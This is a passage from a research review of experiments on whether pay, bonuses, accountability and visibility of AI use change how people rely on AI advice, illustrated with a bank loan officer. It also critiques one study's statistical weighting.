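The participants also could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had some reason to trust an AI's answer about a film, so following the advice was not necessarily careless, even though it was a mistake in hindsight.

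To find out whether pay helps people tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to include both.

### Right and wrong advice, with pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied payment for correct answers when AI advice was available. In their third experiment, 450 people answered questions that, like the bat-and-ball problem, have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult an AI chatbot on every question except one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

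About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The other participants got no bonus and no feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed the advice when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
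| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers on the question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows count only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. People who received pay and feedback rejected more of the wrong advice and slightly less of the right advice, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

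The design can't show whether the pay or the feedback was responsible, because everyone received both or neither. The feedback may well have mattered more. Someone told that her first answer was wrong learns that the questions contain traps and, if she copied the chatbot's answer, that the chatbot makes mistakes. She could use what she learned on the next question even without a bonus.

On the question without AI, pay and feedback together raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. In the Nairobi experiment, raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 improved results on similar questions by only 10 points. The participants and questions differed, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it seems unlikely that 20 cents and a lottery entry produced the entire 22-point gain. Two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback, would have shown how much each contributed.

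This matters to the bank because it can offer an officer a bonus tomorrow but can't immediately tell her whether a borrower will repay. If feedback produced most of the improvement, a bonus alone would help her much less than these results suggest.

Shaw and Nave also measured how often people who rejected wrong advice found the right answer. In the group with pay and feedback, people rejected the advice and answered correctly in 37% of cases, and rejected it but answered incorrectly in about 5%, so those who doubted the chatbot could usually solve the problem themselves. In another of their experiments, which had no bonus, some people had only 30 seconds per question. They rejected wrong advice and answered correctly in 6% of cases, and rejected it but answered incorrectly in 14%. A bank that pays for accuracy but also sets a demanding daily quota may get more rejected recommendations without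 many more good decisions.

### Pay that made people follow an algorithm more

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with pay and feedback followed correct advice slightly more often. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with help from an algorithm. Some received a fixed payment, some earned money for their own performance and others competed in a tournament. Both kinds of performance pay made people rely on the algorithm more overall than the fixed payment did.

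Greiner and colleagues contrast this with two older experiments, one by Ashton in 1990 and one by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 on predicting honours. In both, incentives seemed to make people put unproductive effort into their own judgments when they could have relied on an algorithm.

Holstein and colleagues' rule doesn't predict that pay will increase reliance. Under a fixed payment the stakes are zero, so people who only wanted to save effort would accept everything the algorithm suggested. Those who made their own estimates must have had another reason, such as enjoying the task or disliking the idea of relying on a machine. Performance pay makes it expensive to act on such preferences. Something similar may have happened in the betting experiments with two lights, where people stopped varying their bets for fun once it cost them money.

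Pay may push people towards whichever answer they believe is more accurate, their own or the machine's. Whether this improves their decisions would then depend on whether that belief is correct. This explanation is speculative, but it would reconcile Greiner and colleagues' result with the others.

### Bonuses that made no difference

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how best to combine human and AI judgments when checking facts. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. People could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers repeated three of their tests with a bonus for accuracy. People in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's wage if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

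The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its own verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Correct without bonus | Correct with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. The margins of error were roughly five or six percentage points either way, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers also ran the two assisted bonus groups a week after the groups without a bonus, and conditions may have changed.

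The bonus made people take longer over each sentence. Among people with no AI help, it also raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

People who saw the AI's verdict did not get the same benefit. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, their odds of giving a correct rating were a little under half those of unassisted people when neither group had a bonus, and about a third when both did. The bonus therefore did not reduce overreliance, even though people spent more time on the task. They may have spent some of that time reading the AI's reasoning, which would have been persuasive but wrong.

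In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) also found no effect of pay. For *Bias in the Loop*, they asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person reviewed ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. They told half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus.

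The offer of a prize had no meaningful effect on accuracy, the share of errors people caught, or how often they rejected a correct suggestion. Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach, that the task may have been too hard, or that people were already doing their best.

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. A typical participant had a 10% chance of winning the prize, so that chance was worth 7.5 pence on average. Participants spent about nine minutes on the tables. If spending twice as long doubled her chance, she would gain an average of 7.5 pence for another nine minutes of work, or about 50 pence an hour.

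People's success also depended heavily on how difficult each suggestion was to judge. They caught 82% of the suggestions that contained a misspelled or invented number, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions counted. One suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

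Making it slightly more work to reject a suggestion had a clearer effect than the prize. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than participants who only had to click "incorrect", so their accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). A bank that makes officers justify every override in writing, but not every acceptance, should expect fewer overrides.

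People's attitudes predicted their performance better than the prize did. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of its correct suggestions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making an officer more sceptical would make her more accurate.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the five experiments in which researchers could count how often people accepted wrong answers. Greiner and colleagues measured reliance on a price estimate, which is harder to classify as right or wrong.

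| Experiment | What people could earn | How they could check the AI | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per correct maze, compared with 1 cent | Trace a path through the maze | Less overreliance |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents per correct answer, minus 10 cents per error | Remember a detail from a film | Somewhat more accurate, few more "I don't know" answers |
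| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer, with feedback | Do a short calculation | More selective, but feedback may explain this |
| Jain and colleagues | An hour's wage for 80% correct | Search the web and weigh the evidence | Slower, no less overreliance |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | Read a table and apply the rules | None |

The size of the payment explains some of the pattern. The prize in Beck and colleagues' experiment was worth less than a penny per table to a typical participant, much less than the 50 cents paid per maze. But a substantial bonus, an hour's wage for rating sentences, did not reduce overreliance, while a gain or loss of 10 cents per film question had some effect.

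The form of the payment may matter as much. In the three experiments where pay seemed to help, every answer affected a person's earnings. In the other two, people had to reach a standard or beat their competitors, so one more correct answer might earn them nothing. Jain and colleagues' participants averaged only about 70% on the hardest sentences, and some may have decided they would never reach 80%.

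Some answers were also much easier to check than others. A person can test an answer to the bat-and-ball problem with one sum, but verifying a sentence may mean reading several websites that disagree. For the same bonus, people should check more when checking is easy. The results from the highlighted mazes fit this explanation, and so do Jain and colleagues' results without a bonus. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict raised their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, while paying unassisted people a bonus raised it only to 68.9%.

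Finally, people can replace a wrong answer with a right one only if they can find the right one. The maze solvers could with enough patience, and so could most of the people who doubted Shaw and Nave's chatbot. But few people could remember the turtle in *Momo*. Even those who never saw the AI's advice got only about 27% of the film questions right, which limited what people could gain by ignoring the advice. People who didn't understand the emissions rules could have studied the table at length without spotting the error.

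These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could test them one at a time, for example by offering maze solvers a prize for finishing in the top 10% instead of 50 cents per maze.

A bank could check which of its AI system's errors its officers miss. Paying officers for each correct decision might help them catch a misread payslip, which they can do by comparing two numbers, but not a misapplied rule that they have never learned.

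## Paying people to work without the AI's answer

When a bank pays for correct decisions, a loan officer earns the same for a right answer whether she read the file or just accepted the AI's answer. The bank could instead pay extra only for decisions she makes herself. Holstein and colleagues worked out how large such a bonus should be and tested it with 180 people. Those who could earn the bonus accepted the AI's answer much less often, but they were right about as often as before. Many seem to have collected the bonus by copying the AI's answer.

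### A bonus that cancels the cost of effort

The bonus, θ, goes to someone who chooses to solve a task herself and gets it right. It changes the rule for when she accepts the AI's advice to

**Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)**

She gets the bonus only when she is right, so on average it is worth θ × P_H to her. If this equals λ, the value she puts on her effort, the fraction is zero. She then accepts advice only when the AI is at least as accurate as she is. The bonus that achieves this is

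θ = λ / P_H

The person in the earlier example would give up £0.005 to avoid solving a task and is right 75% of the time, so her bonus should be 0.005/0.75, or about £0.0067. With this bonus added to the £0.06 reward, solving the task is worth £0.045 to her and accepting the AI's answer is worth £0.042, so she solves it. Over 100 tasks, her employer pays £5.00 instead of £4.20 and gets five more right answers, at 16 pence each. Raising the ordinary reward to get the same result cost 81 pence per extra right answer.

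A bonus can also be too large. If the reward and the bonus are both £0.03, the threshold in this example rises to 1.33. No AI can be right more than 100% of the time, so she would never accept its advice.

### Thirty images in five minutes

Participants classified distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose to classify the image themselves. If they chose to classify it, a second screen showed the categories without the AI's answer. They had five minutes in total for 30 images.

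The researchers chose ten images on which the AI was right and people usually struggled, ten on which the AI was wrong and people usually did well, and ten on which the AI and people did about equally well. The AI was right on half of the images overall. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment could have got about 25 of the 30 right.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80.

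| Scheme | Pay for any right answer | Bonus for choosing to solve and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Bonus on every image | 3p | 3p |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50% |

The bonus schemes also halved the ordinary reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding a bonus from that of paying less for accepted answers.

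| | Standard | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The next table divides the images by who was stronger.

| | Standard | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer** | | | |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
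| AI stronger | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Person stronger | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Correct answers** | | | |
| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Person stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

When the AI was wrong and people on standard pay were likely to do better, they accepted only 22% of its answers, which left little overreliance for a bonus to remove. Acceptance fell most on images where the AI was stronger. People made fewer mistakes on those images, although rejecting better advice should have led to more.

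### Collecting the bonus with the AI's answer

Many people probably chose "solve" and then entered the AI's answer, which they had just seen. The AI was right on all the images where it was stronger, so the only way to get one of them right was to give the same answer. The figures in the table imply that people who chose to solve these images were right about 30% of the time on standard pay and about 77% of the time with a bonus on every image. A 3p bonus is unlikely to have made people that much better at recognising images that others had found hard.

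Holstein and colleagues also measured how often people chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer. The rate was 17.3% with standard pay, 45.4% with a bonus on every image and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Not all of these answers were copied. People on standard pay had nothing to gain by copying, so their 17.3% was probably honest agreement. People who solve more images will also agree with the AI more often. One participant described taking the bonus "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up". That person may have recognised the image without help, but the bonus still didn't make them think any harder.

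The bonus formula leaves out this third option. Here are the average gains in the worked example when the AI is right 70% of the time and the reward and bonus are both 3p.

| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | £0.021 |
| Choose "solve" and enter the AI's answer | £0.042 |
| Actually solve the task | £0.040, after subtracting the cost of effort |

Copying is worth more than solving. The last two amounts are the same as those for accepting and solving with the standard 6p reward, so the bonus leaves the original problem in place and only adds a click. Even the ideal bonus of £0.0067 fails if copying is possible, because copying would then be worth £0.047 and solving £0.045. Targeting the bonus at tasks where the AI's answer is probably wrong makes copying less attractive.

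The bonus may also have been larger than the researchers intended. They set it assuming that an image takes 20 seconds to solve, so someone who solved every image would finish 15. People with a bonus on every image finished 27 on average, or one every 11 seconds. Copying probably explains some of that speed, but solving also seems to have taken less time than expected.

A bank could prevent simple copying by asking the officer for her decision before showing her the AI's recommendation. This wouldn't stop people from consulting another AI system, which is a particular problem with online workers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. It proposes scoring workers by how well their answers agree with one another after accounting for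 what an AI would have answered, so answers merely copied from an AI add little to a worker's score.

### Which results survive an ordinary test

The reported differences in accuracy are about one percentage point, yet Holstein and colleagues describe them as highly significant. For two groups of n people each, the usual t statistic is roughly

t = d × √(n/2)

where d is Cohen's d. With 60 people per group and a d of 0.087 for the targeted bonus, t should be about 0.48. A result normally needs a t of about 2 to count as statistically significant. The paper reports 5.04.

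The discrepancy probably comes from the way the researchers weighted participants. They wanted to give more weight to people whose scores were more precise, for example because they had completed more images. Each person's weight was approximately

n / (p × (1 − p))

where n is now the number of images completed and p the share answered correctly. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109, and 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. If a t-test treats this total as the number of people, a d of 0.087 gives a t of about 5, almost exactly the reported value.

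This mistake is easy to make. The t-test in statsmodels, a statistics package, assumes the weights add up to the sample size, according to its documentation. Holstein and colleagues don't name the software they used, so the explanation is an inference, but it fits the numbers closely.

The weights also distort the acceptance rates, where p is the share of answers a person accepted. Someone who accepted one answer in 25 gets more than six times the weight of someone who accepted half. As a result, the 13.0% reported for the bonus on every image is lower than the rate for any of the three types of image, which would be impossible for an ordinary average. Averaging the three types equally still shows large drops in acceptance, from about 48% with standard pay to 21% with a bonus on every image and 33% with the targeted bonus.

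The table gives estimates of the results an ordinary test would produce in a comparison with standard pay. They are approximate because the reported values of d also depend on the weights.

| Result | d | Approximate t |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus on every image: less acceptance | −1.59 | −8.7 |
| Targeted bonus: less acceptance | −1.34 | −7.3 |
| Bonus on every image: more "solved" answers that match the AI's | 1.68 | 9.2 |
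| Targeted bonus: less acceptance where the person was stronger | −0.45 | −2.4 |
| Targeted bonus: more correct where the person was stronger | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Bonus on every image: overall accuracy | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Targeted bonus: overall accuracy | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The bonuses clearly changed which button people pressed, but none of the differences in accuracy held up statistically. The most promising difference was a gain of about seven percentage points from the targeted bonus on images where people were stronger. An experiment would need about 250 people per group to test an effect of that size properly.

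### More mental load and fewer images

The weighting doesn't affect the results on mental load or the number of images completed. People with the targeted bonus reported a heavier mental load than those on standard pay (about 4.6 against 4.2 on a questionnaire, p = 0.027), while a bonus on every image made almost no difference. This is consistent with the targeted bonus leading to more real work and the bonus on every image leading to more copying.

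The three groups completed different numbers of images (p = 0.023), mainly because the targeted group completed fewer than the group with a bonus on every image. Holstein and colleagues estimate that mental load explains about 26% of the drop between standard pay and the targeted bonus, but the estimate is too uncertain to mean much.

Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 16.3 right answers per person with standard pay, 17.0 with a bonus on every image and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. A bank with a long queue of applications might therefore get fewer good decisions per hour from the targeted scheme, even if its officers became slightly more accurate.

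Another experiment found weaker evidence that rewarding effort makes people feel they are working harder. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received an effort-based reward while learning with AI reported only 0.29 points more mental effort on a nine-point scale than people who had only the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What an employer would need to know

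To set θ, a bank has to know how much an officer dislikes the effort of reviewing a file and how often she would be right without help. Both vary by officer and by file. Researchers can try to put a price on the effort, as in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), an experiment on how much money AI writing help was worth to 379 people. But people may value such help partly because it improves their work, in which case its price would overstate λ.

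If the bank charged a fee of λ for the AI's answer, accepting would no longer have an advantage over solving, and the bank wouldn't need to know the officer's accuracy. She also couldn't copy an answer she hadn't paid to see. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used such a fee in an experiment with logic puzzles, deducting 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request for help. The AI was always right, however, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fee protects people from wrong advice.

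A targeted bonus also requires an AI system whose confidence is accurate. If the system assigns 95% confidence to a wrong recommendation, the officer gets no bonus for checking it.

### When the AI is usually right

As the AI improves, the officer should ignore it on fewer files. If it becomes more accurate than she is on nearly all files, a large bonus for working alone pays her to make worse decisions, and a bonus of exactly λ/P_H rarely changes what she does. The bank would then mostly need her to catch the AI's occasional errors.

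Paying her for accuracy becomes very expensive at that point. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this as the "human-AI contracting paradox", a term from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose the officer values the effort of checking a recommendation at £0.50, and checking reveals any error. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, she needs at least £5 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, she needs £50, and the bank has to pay it on almost every file. According to Wharton, a firm may sensibly accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Oversight costs less if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

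Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under their assumptions no payment based only on accuracy avoids this problem, including bonuses for reaching a target and payments based on random spot checks. They propose planting tasks with deliberately wrong AI answers and paying a bonus for correcting them, which workers can't earn by copying the AI. If 5% of the officer's files are planted and each correction earns £10, checking is worth an average of £0.50 per file to her, however rarely the AI makes a real mistake.

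The officer must not be able to recognise the planted files, and the bank must keep their wrong recommendations from affecting real applicants. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected, which could solve both problems. They assume that someone who finds no error leaves the AI's answer alone. But a loan officer who has only two options could reverse every recommendation and collect every bonus without reading anything, so the bank would also have to penalise her for overturning good advice. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, where they assumed people would respond rationally to the bonus.

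## Experiments on accountability when a machine gives advice

A loan officer who earns nothing extra for checking an AI system's recommendations might still check them if she has to answer for her decisions. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, at first with automated aids in flight simulators. Students who were held accountable for their accuracy missed fewer of the machine's errors, but professional pilots did not respond the same way. In a recent experiment, freelancers followed an AI's advice less and made more mistakes when their evaluator could see how often they followed it.

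### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Automated aids can lead to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it. They make commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how often students made these errors when nobody held them accountable. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students steered with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when they passed marked points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

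Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still handled more events correctly overall (89 of 100, against 84) because the aid was usually right.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also had the correct information on the same screen. Many of these errors therefore look strategic in Kennedy's terms, the kind that accountability should reduce.

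Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this by holding students accountable for different parts of a similar task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that accountability also improved performance on the task as a whole. Students seem to have paid attention to whatever they were accountable for, and someone who expects to explain her steering, for example, has no extra reason to look at the gauges.

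In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional airline pilots flying simulated flights in an automated cockpit. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Pilots already answer for their work, so a researcher's instructions may have added little, much as Kennedy suspected of auditors. The result about feeling accountable is a correlation from an unplanned analysis. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, and pilots who have just flown well may be more willing to say they felt accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier report on the same research,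 also describes its successful participants as those who "perceived themselves as accountable". Employers can't directly make people feel accountable, though they can announce a review.

Two later experiments with students and other volunteers were small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of aid reliability and accountability had only 13 students, so the difference could have disappeared by chance.

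In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) tested whether accountability works when no researcher is in charge of the session. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half heard that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but did not differ significantly in how hard they found the work or how prepared they felt to justify their actions. The comparison exaggerates what an employer could achieve by announcing a review, since few employees believe that nobody keeps a record of their work.

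### Telling people that the decision is theirs

Employers often respond to the risk of automation bias by reminding staff that the final decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters.

Participants picked the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with help from a dashboard that rated the applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

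All participants read a printed description of the dashboard. One group also read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

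| Group | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct picks out of 5, first job | Correct picks out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 with the description only), but it did not significantly increase their checking or improve their choice of applicants. The warning about errors led people to open more pages, but it did not significantly improve their choices either.

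Both notices told people to verify the dashboard's ratings, but only the warning increased checking, so the instruction can't explain the difference. The warning also gave people a reason to think that checking would reveal errors. Kupfer and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier flight simulation, in which people who learned about automation bias did better than people who were only prompted to verify the system. Having a second crew member did not help.

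The notice about responsibility met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. People read it before they saw any applicants, they didn't know what the questioner thought, and they expected questions about their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that it failed because accountability for outcomes helps less than accountability for process, but this doesn't fit well with a notice that promised questions about people's reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the notice may have added little because people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them. It was also only a few sentences on paper, like the notice that had no effect on professional regulators.

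The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. With about 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Every group averaged more than four correct picks out of five, which left little room to improve. People who opened more of the individual pages chose better applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so checking may have been worthwhile even though the notice didn't lead people to check more.

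People who read the warning rated their own decisions higher than people who read only the description (4.26 against 3.72), but their choices were not significantly better. Similarly, a loan officer who has opened every document may feel surer of her decision even if she found nothing useful in them.

### When an evaluator can see the use of AI

A reviewer may see both the loan officer's decisions and how often she accepted the AI's recommendation, which most systems can record. The officer may wonder what the reviewer will infer about her from that number.

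Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how people respond when such a number is visible. Almog posed as an ordinary employer on Upwork, a freelance work website, and hired 450 people in the United States for $10 each to categorise 50 blurred images. The workers had done similar jobs before, and were told that 30% of them would be chosen for a second session at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist.

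For each image, workers first chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". They then saw the answer of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two answers differed, workers could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

Almog randomly assigned workers to three groups. In one, the HR specialist would see only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In the other two, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All three groups read that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same kind of AI help, so workers had no stated reason to avoid the AI.

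The table combines the two groups whose use of AI was visible, because their results were nearly identical.

| | Use of AI hidden | Use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |
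| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

The drops in switching and final accuracy were significant at the 1% level. Workers whose use of AI was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, a difference significant only at the 10% level, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, the workers may have supplied more labor on a task where more labor doesn't help, since looking at a blurred image for two more seconds may not make it any clearer.

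The workers whose use of AI was visible used it less, and they didn't make up for this by rejecting mainly its wrong answers. Almog took the group whose use was hidden and simulated cancelling 14% of their switches at random. This reduced their average gain from AI help from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The workers whose use was visible gained 20.3 points, so their extra caution was about as useful as ignoring the AI at random.

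Workers relied on the AI too little. A worker who always took its answer would have got about 85% right, more than the average in any group, and no worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's. The averages also imply that when the AI and a worker disagreed, the AI was right at least two-thirds of the time and the worker at most about a fifth of the time. Workers still often kept their own answers, and did so more when someone could see their use of the AI. Some workers combined their judgment with the AI's well enough to beat its 85%, but their share fell from 24.7% to 18.5% under observation.

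### A penalty for accepting good advice

Almog explains the result with a rule similar to Holstein and colleagues', but with a penalty for using AI in place of a cost of effort. In the notation used earlier, a worker should

**Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H + k**

Here k is the penalty the worker expects from the evaluator for using the AI once more, measured in units of accuracy. If she expects three switches to lower her evaluation as much as one wrong answer, k is one-third. Suppose she is 60% sure of her answer and the AI is 85% likely to be right. Switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, but the penalty equals about 33 points, so she keeps her answer. If the evaluator can't see the switch, k is zero and she switches.

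This rule leaves out effort because the workers had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, so accepting it couldn't save them any work. A loan officer who sees the recommendation first can accept it without judging the file herself. The wish to avoid that work makes her too willing to accept advice, but the fear of looking dependent on the AI makes her less willing. If she is accepting poor recommendations, a little embarrassment about her acceptance rate could improve her decisions. But it could also lead her to reject good recommendations on files she can't judge better herself.

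She could also respond to the penalty without doing more work. If her manager watches only her acceptance rate, she can lower it by overturning a few recommendations at random. The workers in Almog's study lost about as much accuracy as if they had done this, though they presumably had reasons for choosing which answers to keep.

### What the workers feared

After the task, Almog let the workers choose which of three statements would appear in public feedback on their Upwork profiles. One praised their effort, one their skill, and one their confidence in their own judgment. Workers whose use of AI had been visible also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used AI more or less than average. They read that heavy use might worry future employers and that the statement they chose could help ease that worry.

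| Statement chosen | Use of AI hidden | Use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

More than twice as many workers chose the statement about confidence when the feedback would mention their use of AI. Almog concludes that they feared heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. In a later questionnaire, returning workers and others rated confidence as the least important trait to signal for work in general but the most important for work with AI.

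The workers believed their choice had real consequences, which makes it more persuasive than an ordinary survey answer. However, the instructions had just told them that heavy use of AI might worry employers. The results therefore show which trait people wanted to defend after being told this, not necessarily what they were thinking about while categorising images.

Almog also tried to reassure one of the two groups whose use of AI was visible by telling them that the HR specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork. Almog expected this to reduce the effect, but it made no difference. Workers often said in the questionnaire that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using less AI. A bank may therefore not solve the problem just by telling its officers that it trusts them.

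### How evaluators judged the use of AI

The workers' fears may have been justified. Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to score 20 profiles of others who had returned, from 0 to 100. Each profile showed the worker's accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. A higher score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner in the next session, and evaluators could earn 25 cents for each correct answer their partner gave. The evaluators therefore had a financial reason to consider only how accurate each worker would be.

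An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did (1.08 points against 1). Of the 93 evaluators, 69 gave significantly lower scores to profiles with more AI use, and only one gave significantly higher scores.

Marking workers down for using the AI more would make sense only if, among workers with the same accuracy, those who had used it more did worse later. This is possible but not obviously likely, because everyone would have the AI's help again in the next session.

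These evaluators were fellow freelancers, so their scores don't show how the HR specialist treated the use of AI. They all came from the groups whose own AI use had been visible, and they had read in the first session that heavy use might worry employers. Reading this may have encouraged them to give heavy users lower scores. But Almog also cites research without this problem. In one study, physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI, and another study found similar penalties in other workplaces.

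People can have reasons other than money to hide their use of AI. In a companion experiment with the same images, Almog found that participants relied less on the AI when others could see them relying on it, even though the observers' opinions had no effect on the participants' pay. By ignoring good advice, they lowered their chances of a bonus.

### Choosing not to know why

Reviewers can ask a loan officer to explain a decision only if she knows something about how it was made. An AI system that explains its recommendations gives her this information, but once she has read that the system counted a borrower's race against him, she can't say later that she didn't know.

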